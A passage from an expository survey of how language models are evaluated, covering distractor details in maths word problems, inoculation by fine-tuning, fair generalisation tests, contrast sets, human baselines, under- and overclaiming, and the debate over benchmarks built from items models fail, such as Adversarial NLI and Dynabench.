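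Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the questions on which meaningless text hurt different models, but Amiraz and colleagues found that the same misleading passages tended to distract all seven of their models. A fixed set of near-miss passages can therefore expose a weakness that many models share, while no fixed list of questions would reveal which answers meaningless text will change. Near misses also matter more to a company that wants to know how many questions its product will answer correctly, because the gains and losses from meaningless text largely cancel out.

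### Irrelevant details in word problems

Research on mathematics has produced a similar dispute. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) repeats an example from a 2023 study. Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. A model solved this problem but failed after the researchers added a sentence about the age of Claire's father.

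*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger test of this kind, GSM-NoOp, made from school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but "five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

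Adding irrelevant details to the problems lowered the accuracy of every model tested. Accuracy fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and significantly even for o1-preview, one of the strongest models of the time. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail didn't restore their accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

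The experiment establishes less than that. In school problems, almost every number is there to be used, so a solver who has learned this convention will look for a use for the five kiwis. Subtracting them is still wrong, but if they had been rotten, leaving them out would have been reasonable. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong forum post, describes a March 2026 rerun on GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The rerun reproduced the original result on the full set of problems, but the effect was "drastically reduced" without the problems where the added detail might matter. Removing problems after the fact can bias a result, so ideally people who haven't seen the models' answers would decide which ones are ambiguous.

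Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, question another part of the original study, in which only names and numbers changed. They retested 20 of the open models using statistics that allow for the difficulty of each original problem, because 50 variants of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Only eight models showed a significant change in accuracy. The new problems also contained larger numbers on average, and after allowing for this, the change was no longer significant in half of those eight. Długosz and colleagues did not examine the irrelevant details, so the kiwi result has to be judged separately.

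*BanglaMATH* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 could still make mistakes when a problem in Bangla contained one irrelevant number. Everyday problems contain such numbers too. Someone working out the cost of a trip may mention the hotel's room number or last year's price, so a fair test of this weakness could start from users' messages.

*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, on 287 word problems. The newest models solved the standard problems almost perfectly but were weaker on problems whose real-world setting was faulty or made no sense. This weakness may matter in a tutoring program, which has to detect when a pupil has miscopied a problem.

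## What does failure on a challenge set prove?

Researchers who gave language models the kiwi problem agreed that 185 was the wrong answer but disagreed about what the mistake showed. Any low score on a challenge set can likewise have several explanations. The model may be unable to handle the phenomenon, or its training data may never have included examples of it. The items may be ambiguous or wrongly labelled. People may also do badly on them, in which case the score is weak evidence of a problem specific to the model.

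In the Stanford lecture *Behavioral Eval of NLU Models, Pt 2* (2023), Potts warns that researchers are tempted to blame the model for failures, because proof that a whole type of network can't learn something attracts attention. Potts thinks they have more often found a gap in the training data, which is a less striking result because more data may fix it.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed an experiment to distinguish between these two explanations. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model on a small amount of new data. The term "inoculation" likens challenge items to the small dose of a pathogen in a vaccine.

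1. Train a model on the original data, then test it on both the original test set and the challenge set. The difference between the scores is the performance gap.
2. Fine-tune the model on a few challenge items, up to 1,000, that are not in the test. Stop once its score on a separate portion of the original data no longer improves.
3. Test it on both sets again.

If the model now does well on both sets, the original training data lacked something that the model could easily learn. If neither score changes, Liu and colleagues conclude that the model itself is weak. If the score on the original set falls, the two sets conflict in some way. For example, the proportions of labels may differ, or one set may contain giveaways that the other lacks.

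They ran the experiment on five of Naik and colleagues' stress tests and on Jia and Liang's added sentences, using two models for each task.

| Challenge set | Share of the gap closed | Original score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap and negation | over 90% with 100 items (ESIM) | stayed high | gap in the training data |
| Spelling and length | little | unchanged | weakness of the model |
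| Numbers | all, with 100 items (ESIM) | fell substantially | conflict between the sets |
| Added sentences in SQuAD | over 60% with 400 items (BiDAF) | fell by 7% | conflict between the sets |

A hundred items amount to less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training data, so the models could overcome the "and true is true" problem with very few examples. But every item in the word-overlap test ends with that phrase, so a model can pass by learning to ignore it. The experiment shows that the models could learn to pass the test, but not that they learned anything about logic.

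The number test is a clearer case. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn arithmetic from so few sentence pairs, so they looked for a shortcut. They found that three rules about the phrases "more than" and "less than", none of which involves comparing numbers, label 82% of the 7,596 items correctly. If neither phrase appears in either sentence, the answer is "contradiction", which is right for all 1,235 such items. If one of them is in the hypothesis, the answer is "neutral", which is right for 2,532 of 2,664. Otherwise the answer is "entailment", which is right for 2,466 of 3,697.

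Spelling errors matter most to users, but concluding that the model is at fault for failing on them may be too strong. A model can easily learn a fixed phrase from 100 examples, but 1,000 misspellings are a small sample of the ways to misspell English, so the models might have needed more data. The weakness also doesn't extend to every neural network, since the transformers that Aspillaga and colleagues tested lost much less on the same test. ESIM scored only 2.5 points lower on the length test than on the original set, so there was little to explain.

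Later experiments found similar trade-offs. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered items about tables. The model's scores improved on difficult altered items but fell on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) addresses the concern that a question-answering model may learn the giveaways in the challenge set instead of the skill.

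One precaution is to test the model on items that differ from those used for fine-tuning. Potts's group did this with negation. "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers", although without "not" the entailment runs the other way. BERT, trained on SNLI, got almost every negated item wrong, as a model would if it ignored "not". After fine-tuning on negated items, it did very well on the test items, even though some of their words appeared only in the test, and it kept its SNLI score. BERT could learn this use of negation, but SNLI contained few examples of it.

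### Fair and unfair tests

*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) argues that a tester should settle this question before running a test. It calls a test fair if the training data is enough to support the generalisation the test requires. Potts illustrates the problem with the series 3, 5, 7. The next number is 9 if the rule is odd numbers and 11 if it is prime numbers. Nobody can tell from the three numbers which rule was intended, so marking either answer wrong would be unreasonable.

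The formal version treats a task as a tree of operations, each passing its result to the next. Training data is fair if, for every operation f and every input i that f can receive, at least one example applies f to i. For sentences such as "if true, then not false", a learner has to see "if … then" with all four combinations of true and false, and "not" with both values. Four of the eight possible sentences are enough, because "true" and "not false" supply the same value. A program that memorised each step could then work out the other four.

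Geiger and colleagues built a fair but difficult inference test from artificial sentences with words such as "every", "some" and "not". After training on 500,000 pairs, four standard networks scored between 47.3% and 54.0%. Two networks designed to compare the premise and hypothesis phrase by phrase scored 80.2% and 90.3%. Since the training data was sufficient to learn the task, the researchers attributed the standard networks' low scores to their design.

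Their argument is stronger than one based on a low score alone, but it depends on what the learner is given. The memorising program receives the tree in advance, while most of the standard networks did not. All the networks also received labels for the intermediate phrases, which ordinary training data doesn't include, and every network failed without them.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, consider the condition too strict. People easily understand sentences with structures they have never encountered, so it is reasonable to expect the same of a model. They agree that any test meeting the condition is fair, but hold that a test can be fair without meeting it.

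Their experiments also show how easily researchers can misjudge why a model fails. In one data set, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects during training, and the test uses them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". A small transformer scored 0%, and earlier researchers had taken such results as evidence that transformers are bad at new structures. Moisio and colleagues added a different kind of phrase, such as "a man painting the spaceship", to the training data as both subject and object. The training data still had no subject like "the pizza in the oven", but the average score rose to 32.0%, with wide variation between runs. When they added the new phrases only as subjects, the score was 0.2%. They think the model needs to see different kinds of noun phrase in the same positions to learn that the phrases are interchangeable.

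Fairness matters when deciding what caused a failure, but it matters much less to a customer. If a voice assistant can't answer misheard questions, its users get no answer, whether or not the training data contained such questions. An unfair test of the model can therefore still be a valid test of the product.

### Models that are prompted

People now mostly use language models by giving them instructions. Most testers don't know what a model was trained on, so they usually can't check whether a test is fair. Many also can't fine-tune the model, so the nearest equivalent to inoculation is to put a few solved challenge items in the prompt.

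*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches, using six versions of each of 1,202 inference items about negation. In some versions, the negation reverses the inference, as in "The cowboy did not fall off a horse", which entails that he did not fall off a racehorse. In others, the negation doesn't affect the inference, as in "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse". In the rest, two negations cancel out.

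DeBERTa, a model related to BERT that had already learned inference from other data sets, scored 5% on the two versions where exactly one negation counts. After fine-tuning on data that included items like those in the test, it scored 100% on all six versions.

The researchers could only prompt InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Given solved examples and asked to reason step by step, it scored 82% overall, but a program that ignores negation would get two thirds of the items right. On items where exactly one negation counts, InstructGPT scored 69% on one version and 43% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the solved examples, it scored 52% and 46%, so the examples helped with only one version.

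By the logic of inoculation, this looks like a weakness of the model. But She and colleagues then put negation into unfinished stories, such as one about Glen, who "is not a fan of learning math" and finds out that his new school requires calculus. The model's continuations made sense 92% of the time without solved examples and 95% with them. The stories were simpler, with no more than one relevant negation each, and there were only 222 of them, but the model could clearly handle negation in a familiar kind of text.

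A prompted model can fail because of how the tester asks. Without solved examples, InstructGPT scored between 50% and 73% overall, depending on which of six prompts was used. Before concluding that a model lacks an ability, a tester should at least try several prompts and a more natural form of the task. Even if the model still does poorly, it might be able to learn the task through fine-tuning. But if users will only type one kind of request, the score on that kind is what matters to them.

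### Contrast sets

Most of the tests above were written from scratch or generated by a program. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends starting from existing test items. Experts, ideally the people who made the data set, make small edits to each item that usually change the correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Jia and Liang instead added text that left the correct answer the same.

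For example, the "with" phrase describes "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but it describes "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". A parser that always connects "with" to "talks" gets the first sentence right and the second wrong.

The experts don't consult a model while they edit, because its errors would influence which edits they make. For many data sets, writing about 1,000 edited items took roughly a week of one person's work.

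Gardner and colleagues did this for ten data sets and tested a strong model on each. Every score fell. The smallest drop was 4.6 points, for judging whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. The largest was 25.7 points, from 79.9 to 54.2, on DROP, a set of reading questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic.

They also report consistency, the percentage of sets in which a model gets the original and all the edited versions right. The parser, which had scored 95.7% on the Penn Treebank, attached 64.7% of the phrases correctly in the original sentences and 46.0% in the edited ones. If its successes on the two were independent, it would be right on both about 30% of the time. Its consistency was only 17.3%, which suggests it usually chose the same attachment regardless of the words after "with".

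The drops in score don't estimate how much worse a model would do for users, because the experts chose which phenomena to edit and how often. Some edits to DROP also made the questions harder by adding reasoning steps, but these were not the main problem, since the model scored 67.5 on them and only 47.3 on questions where the experts had changed the order of events.

### Comparing models with people

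A score of 54 means something different if people score 95 than if they score 60. Gardner and colleagues therefore tested themselves on at least 100 original items from each of four data sets, along with an edited version of each item, and nobody answered items they had written. On film reviews, their accuracy was 94.3% before editing and 93.9% after, so the edits hadn't made the reviews noticeably harder to judge. On Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell who a passage is referring to, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1. Nearly half of the model's drop may therefore come from harder or less clear items. Gardner and colleagues did not report human scores for DROP, the data set where the model's score fell most.

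Human scores also depend on who takes the test. On HANS, linguists did much better than crowdworkers. The linguists' score shows that the items have defensible answers, but the crowdworkers' score is a better guide to how ordinary readers would answer.

People sometimes disagree without anyone making an error. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) points out that many inference labels depend on judgment, so a careful person will sometimes disagree with the majority and lose points. If a test-maker kept only the items where that person disagreed with the majority, the person could score 0%.

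Human scores can also make models look too good. A later lecture, Stanford's *Behavioral Evaluation of NLU Models, Pt 5* (2023), shows SQuAD's public ranking, where people matched the expected answer exactly about 87% of the time and 30 systems did better. But a person who copies one extra word fails to match exactly, and a system trained on SQuAD can learn where its annotators usually begin and end an answer. Some of the systems' lead may come from this rather than from better reading.

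### Underclaiming

Even when a test is well designed, its results apply only to the models tested. Bowman uses "underclaiming" for statements that make the best current systems seem much less capable than they are. For example, papers often cite Jia and Liang's 2017 results as a limitation of neural networks in general, but by 2019 newer models had roughly halved the error rate. With the most harmful sentences added, the system that did best on ordinary SQuAD in 2017 scored 39 F1, while BERT scored 64 and XLNet scored 69. A 2020 paper still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

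Careful analysis takes time, which is part of the problem. Bowman looked at ten randomly chosen papers from a 2021 conference that analysed the weaknesses and workings of language models. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. The median delay between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years. Anyone reviewing such research will therefore compare the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones.

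The difference can be large. On one small set of Winograd schemas, BERT did slightly worse than chance and DeBERTa scored 96%. Three neural models did badly on Glockner and colleagues' one-word substitutions in 2018, but Potts later found that a ready-made RoBERTa model, trained on MultiNLI, got nearly all the entailments and contradictions right.

Bowman also objects to general claims based on items that researchers selected because a model got them wrong, since the selection itself produces the low score.

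Bowman thinks underclaiming backfires, even though it may discourage companies from using unreliable systems. A company that uses a system to screen job applications can see that it works well for the company's purposes. If researchers have told the company that such systems don't understand language, it has less reason to believe them when they say, correctly, that the system is biased. Researchers and governments also need an accurate picture of current abilities to prepare for the effects of stronger systems, including job losses and mass surveillance.

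Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. This would not require researchers to assume that newer models have solved the problem, which they can only find out by running the test again on those models. XLNet still lost 20 points on the added sentences, so a researcher in 2019 would have been wrong to dismiss the weakness.

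### Overclaiming

Bowman thinks exaggerated success is just as real a problem and can lead companies to use systems where mistakes do serious harm. A prominent 2018 paper claimed that machine translation had reached human parity, a claim Bowman regards as severely overstated.

High average scores encourage such claims even when nobody intends to mislead. If crowdworkers leave the same gaps in the training and test data, a model can do well on the test without the ability it is supposed to measure. Gardner and colleagues argue that this explains much of the difference between scores on the original test sets and on contrast sets. An average can also hide a specific failure. InstructGPT, for example, averaged 82% but failed on negation.

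Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning they can show that a model lacks an ability but can't confirm that it has one, because nobody can write every relevant variation. The same is true of other tests.

Potts demonstrates this with a program that labels numbers as odd or even. It stores the correct labels for 4, 21, 32, 36 and 63 and labels every other number odd, so it fails on 22. An improved version looks up the last word of the number's name. It labels "twenty-two" and several other new examples correctly but fails on "sixteen". Potts found both flaws by looking inside the programs, which is much harder with a neural network.

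## What goes wrong when test items are chosen because a model fails them?

Neural networks are hard to inspect, so people often look for a network's flaws by trying inputs until it makes a mistake. These mistakes help the network's developer, but using them to test other models as well favours some models over others for reasons that have little to do with ability.

### From two invented players to a public platform

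In *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*, Smith (2012) proposed an evaluation with three roles, which people or programs could play. "John" selects real sentences that illustrate some phenomenon. "Zellig" makes a corrupted version of each. "Claude", named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, sees the two versions in random order and must pick out the corrupted one. Claude's score is the share of pairs it gets right, so guessing gives 50%, and Zellig tries to keep that score low.

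According to Smith, a good Zellig "stumps the Claudes of the day, but not all to the same degree". If every Claude fails equally, the test is hard but can't rank them. Smith also had two concerns that turned out to be well founded. The result could depend on the peculiarities of one opponent, so Smith advised testing each player against a range of them, and researchers might focus too much on the score and lose sight of the language.

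Five years later, researchers tried something similar as a competition called Build It Break It, described in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017). "Builders" submitted systems that judged whether a film review was positive or negative. "Breakers" looked at the systems' output on some sample reviews, then took other real sentences and changed each one slightly. For example, a breaker might change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", hoping that a system would take "mad" as a complaint. The original and changed sentences broke a system if it judged only one of them correctly, so the failure could be traced to the change.

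Each of the six systems broke on between 24% and 29% of the pairs. All six missed the change from "a little too willing" to "just willing enough", which turns a criticism into mild praise. The breakers supplied their own labels. Ettinger and colleagues found some of these questionable and recommended having outsiders check disputed labels in future. The competition kept all the pairs, including those that broke no system, so the selection did not guarantee that any system would fail.

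Later projects kept only the items that models failed. *Adversarial NLI*, an inference set, did this for its test items in 2019, and the target model scored zero on its first round. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to questions about Wikipedia passages. In September 2020 a group led from Facebook opened a website where anyone could try to fool current models, starting with inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presents this as a new way to build benchmarks. *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI* (Kiela, 2022) demonstrates the site with sentences such as "I was served rather the opposite of haute cuisine."

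### One round of Adversarial NLI

In the first round, the target model was a version of BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The collection went as follows:

1. A crowdworker, the writer, received a short Wikipedia passage and a label, such as "entailment", and wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label.
2. The model labelled the pair, and the writer saw how probable it considered each label.
3. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
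4. If the model was wrong, the writer explained what might have fooled it. Two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement between them.
5. The researchers built the test set from confirmed errors only. The training set also included the hypotheses that the model had labelled correctly.
6. They trained a stronger model on the enlarged data and began the next round against it.

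In one passage from the third round, a goose ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer's hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral".

Nie and colleagues tried to avoid some problems of earlier data sets. They reserved some writers for the test set, so that a model couldn't benefit from having learned their habits. In the second and third rounds, the program picked the target for each attempt at random from a group of RoBERTa models, to stop writers from exploiting the quirks of a single model.

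The share of the writers' hypotheses that produced a confirmed error was 18.3% in the first round, 8.1% in the second, and 8.6% in the third, which drew on a wider range of texts. The average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4. These error rates include the model's successes as well as its failures, so they are a better guide to its quality than its score on the failures alone, provided the writers are equally skilled and the passages equally difficult.

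*Beat the AI* used BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa as separate target models. The writer asked a question and highlighted the answer in the passage. The writer won if the model's answer had an F1 overlap of 40 or less with the highlighted one. This threshold kept writers from winning just because a model answered "New York City" instead of "New York". Writers beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time and RoBERTa 44.0% of the time.

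### Filtering without writers

A program can also select difficult items from an existing collection. The best-known procedure is AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced to remove giveaways from a large set of Winograd-style problems. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI in these steps:

1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the data, then set that tenth aside. Use the trained model to turn every remaining item into a list of numbers that represents it.
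2. Split the remaining items at random into two parts. Train a simple classifier on the numbers for one part and have it predict the labels of the other. Repeat this with many different splits.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions for it divided by the number of all predictions for it.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, provided that the scores are above a set threshold.
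5. Repeat from step 2 until too few items exceed the threshold or the set reaches its minimum size.

Suppose an item is in the held-out part of 20 splits and the classifiers label it correctly in 18. Its score is 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.75 it is a candidate for removal. If a giveaway such as "nobody" makes the label predictable, removing the item improves the dataset. But the classifiers use numbers from a model already trained on the task, so an item can also be predictable because the model has learned the task. The procedure doesn't distinguish between these cases.

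After filtering, the best model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62%, while Le Bras and colleagues report that human accuracy remained high. They also trained RoBERTa on the filtered data and tested it on HANS, a set of word-overlap traps. Its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3% on traps where the hypothesis is an unbroken string of words from the premise, even though the filtered set was a third as large as the original. Its accuracy hardly changed on Naik and colleagues' stress tests. Filtering therefore seems to have removed some shortcuts from the training data, but this doesn't establish that the remaining items make a fair test.

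### The case for selecting failures

Older benchmarks quickly stopped being informative. GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, was supposed to be too hard for the methods of its time, but Kiela and colleagues note that models reached its ceiling within a year. Models soon topped the ranking of a harder successor too, even though they still failed simple challenge items.

Easy items also waste money. According to Bowman and Dahl, detecting an improvement in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They estimate that an inference set of 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost more than a million dollars. A small set of difficult items would be far cheaper.

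Another argument is that designers only test for problems they have thought of. Bowman and Dahl acknowledge that experts tend to write items about phenomena that other experts already study. Similarly, researchers who remove giveaways by hand can remove only those they recognise. Crowdworkers trying to fool a model aren't limited to known phenomena. A linguist working from a catalogue of phenomena probably wouldn't have thought of using the goose's name to test what a crowd believes.

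Kiela and colleagues add that if people rely on a model in critical systems, its worst performance matters more than its average. This is a good reason to look for failures, but it doesn't show that the failures make a good benchmark for comparing models.

### Different or better

Bowman and Dahl share these concerns about benchmarks but think selecting failures is the wrong remedy. One of their objections is that the test stops covering skills the target model has already mastered. If that model handles simple negation reliably, few items that test it will remain, and a later model could get negation wrong without losing any points.

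To see their objection about rankings, suppose three models answer the same 1,000 questions, and a researcher makes a new test from the 100 that model A gets wrong.

| Model | Errors in all 1,000 | Errors among A's 100 | Score on all 1,000 | Score on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| B | 100 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| C | 50 | 50 | 95% | 50% |

C is the best model. It corrects half of A's errors and makes no new ones. B is only as good as A, but it makes different mistakes, and 90 of them are on questions that A got right, which the new test leaves out. B therefore beats C by 40 points. In general, a model's score on such a test is

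1 − (errors it shares with A) / (A's errors),

so the test measures how little a model resembles A in its mistakes. The researcher could recover the correct ranking by adding back the questions that A got right, with the proper weight, but a published set of failures doesn't include them.

A developer who wants to top the ranking thus has a reason to make a model different from the target model instead of making it better. Bowman and Dahl suggest that they could do this by training the new model on none of the text the target model learned from.

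*Adversarial NLI* reports a real example. The table gives the accuracy of two models trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI. Guessing would give about 33% accuracy on each test.

| Test | Target of the selection | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI pairs | none | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| First round | BERT | 0.0 | 47.6 |
| Second round | RoBERTa models | 28.9 | 25.4 |
| Third round | RoBERTa models | 28.8 | 22.1 |

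RoBERTa does better than BERT on ordinary pairs and much better on the items that fooled BERT. BERT does better on the items that fooled RoBERTa models, but that doesn't show it is the better model. Both models did worse than guessing in the later rounds, so the item writers had also found weaknesses that the two share.

The target models' own scores are even less informative. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each of their three models on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. On the questions each model had originally failed, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 0% to 19.7% for BERT, 15.7% for RoBERTa and 10.7% for BiDAF. Some of the questions had entered the set because of chance in a single training run.

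In the 2022 talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman went further and called the method "unfixably broken" for building test sets. The method can give a score of zero to any model that makes even one error or debatable judgment, so Bowman regarded the absolute score as meaningless and warned that quoting it as a measure of ability can lead to underclaiming. Bowman still considered the method useful for collecting training data, analysing a model's behaviour and comparing the robustness of a fixed group of models. Bowman and Dahl had likewise suggested periodic competitions to see which system is hardest to fool. Each system would face its own attackers, so none would gain an advantage by being unlike the model used to choose the test items.

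### Eighteen models as targets

How much these problems matter in practice depends on how similar real models' errors are. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this by using 18 models both as targets and as the models tested. The models ranged from a small one trained on a million words to the largest versions of DeBERTa. The data sets were SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense.

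The researchers adapted AFLite so that the simple classifiers learned only from training items and then filtered the evaluation items separately. They did this for every target model, repeated it with different random samples, and tested all 18 models on each filtered set.

The filtered sets were harder. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI evaluation set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model. Stronger target models generally produced sets that were harder for all the models, not just the target.

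The rankings, however, depended on which model had done the filtering. On the two inference sets, strong targets scrambled the order. On the common-sense tests, the better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied. Nearly every model fell several places when the target was based on the same pretrained model, and none rose. (The weakest models couldn't fall because they were already last.)

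Some of the scrambling comes from chance rather than bias. After filtering with a strong target, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on the inference sets, where guessing scores 33%. With scores this close, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. Phang and colleagues point out that we should expect this if the remaining items are hard for every model. But chance alone wouldn't consistently push down models that share a base with the target, so that finding is better evidence of unfairness than the scrambling is.

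They also examined the labels in SNLI and MultiNLI, where five people had labelled each evaluation item and the majority label counted as correct. The stronger the target, the less these people had agreed about the surviving items. Those items may be difficult, ambiguous or simply mislabelled, and the experiment can't separate these possibilities. In any case, differences between models on such a set depend heavily on items that people dispute.

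When test items are chosen because a model fails them, items with wrong labels make up a larger share of the set as models improve, unless people check every item carefully. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items have the wrong label, and a model gives the true answer on those 10 and on 95% of the other 990. It will be marked wrong on 59.5 items on average, and 17% of those are errors in the answer key. If a better model gives the true answer on the same 10 and on 99% of the rest, it will be marked wrong on 19.9 items on average, and about half of those are errors in the key.

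Human checks help, but the questions that pass them can still be hard for people. In *Beat the AI*, a question stayed in the test only if at least one of three other people could answer it. Even so, people scored 78.5 F1 on the questions that BiDAF had failed and 73.7 on those that RoBERTa had failed. Using RoBERTa, the stronger model, therefore made the questions harder for people as well as for models.

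Phang and colleagues found similar effects in *Adversarial NLI* and *Beat the AI*, but only two of their 18 models had been targets for those datasets, too few for a firm conclusion. A later version of the study, by Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022), added a program that alters existing items to fool a model, and reached the same conclusion about the rankings. The researchers don't reject these methods altogether, but they advise evaluating many different models and never using the target model's own score to measure a set's difficulty.

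### Do the failures make good training data?

Even if the items a model fails make a poor test, training on them might improve models in ways that ordinary data doesn't. Bartolo and colleagues found encouraging evidence for this. When they added questions that RoBERTa had answered wrongly to SQuAD's training data, RoBERTa's F1 score on new questions of that kind rose from 26.7 to 45.9, and its score on ordinary SQuAD questions didn't fall.

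But people who are trying to fool a model may write different questions from the start, so comparing their questions with an older data set mixes several effects. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, separated these effects by randomly assigning crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a model called ELECTRA, and the third just wrote questions. All three received the same 10,000 passages and the same base pay, and those trying to fool a model earned a 15-cent bonus for each success. The 984 people who took part wrote more than 150,000 questions.

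The researchers then made three training sets of 11,300 questions each. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random selection of all the questions from the same writers. The third came from the writers who had no model to fool. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers RoBERTa gave after training on each set. The last column uses real Google queries from a version of Natural Questions.

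| Training questions | Test: questions that fooled BERT | Test: ordinary crowdworker questions | Test: Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 49.2 | 67.9 | 41.4 |
| Random selection from the same writers | 48.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| Ordinary writers | 42.9 | 74.4 | 51.0 |

Training on questions a model had failed improved performance on other such questions but reduced it on everything else. The middle row shows nearly all of the gain on difficult questions and almost none of the loss on Natural Questions. The questions people wrote to fool a model were useful, and most of the harm came from discarding the ones that hadn't fooled it.

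Kaushik and colleagues also tested their models on 12 other question-answering data sets. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did worse on these than models trained on the ordinary ones, and adding the adversarial questions to existing data produced a similar pattern. They noticed that more of the adversarial questions than the ordinary ones required reasoning about numbers.

These results are more compatible with *Beat the AI* than they seem. In that paper, BERT scored 69.8 F1 on Natural Questions after training on questions that had beaten BiDAF, a weak model, and 68.2 after training on SQuAD questions. It scored only 62.4 after training on questions that had beaten RoBERTa, a stronger model. Questions that beat a stronger model are less like the ones people normally ask, and Kaushik and colleagues used strong models throughout.

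### The Dynabench replies

Kiela and colleagues anticipated many of these objections. They conceded that collecting only failures risks producing unnatural text, and recommended combining these failures with ordinary data, preferably naturally occurring, to measure both average and worst-case performance. In their sentiment project, they asked some writers to edit a sentence from a real review instead of inventing one, which produced more varied sentences.

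They proposed using several models with different designs at once to make a test less dependent on one target. This should help, since an error that many models share is less likely to be an accident of one training run. But it doesn't remove the incentive to be different, because a new model can still make mistakes that none of the targets made. Phang and colleagues also expect the disputed labels to remain a problem, since they found them with every target. Kiela and colleagues admit that they have no guarantee for models that don't exist yet, but they assume that a varied group of good models is a reasonable stand-in.

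Another risk is that item writers concentrate on a model's latest weakness while newer models lose skills tested in earlier rounds. The proposed remedy is to keep testing on all the old rounds and on good conventional test sets. This largely answers the complaint about disappearing skills, but only because the conventional sets put those skills back into the evaluation.

Choosing items this way also costs more. An item for *Adversarial NLI* cost about a dollar to write and check, compared with 50 cents for SNLI and 64 cents for MultiNLI. Kiela and colleagues hoped that the harder sets would last longer, but the evidence from *Beat the AI* was already mixed in 2020. RoBERTa eventually scored 73.2 F1 on the questions that BiDAF had failed, not far below the human score of 78.5, while the questions that RoBERTa had failed remained difficult.

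In a 2022 talk, Kiela presented new evidence that repeated rounds improve models. A study led by Eric Wallace ran 20 rounds of collection instead of three, using only ten passages so that the researchers could afford it. The data was more varied and contained fewer giveaways than ordinary crowdworker data, and the models improved on a separate test that experts had written to cover a wide range of inferences. The study therefore supports collecting failures for training, but the evidence that this worked comes from a more conventional test. Kiela still listed how unnatural adversarial data is, and how much that matters, as an open question.

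Collected failures can also help people decide what to test. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) labels the development items of *Adversarial NLI* by hand according to the kind of inference each requires, so developers can see which kinds a model most often gets wrong. Bowman recommends this as a first step. Researchers would then carefully collect a representative sample of the phenomena that the failures revealed, including cases that models get right.

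### Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA

Makers of tests for recent language models have used the same kind of selection. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues invited specialists to submit very difficult questions with short, checkable answers. They tried each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1, and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed it, although a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model guessed correctly. Of about 70,000 attempted submissions, roughly 13,000 passed this stage, and the final set has 2,500 questions.

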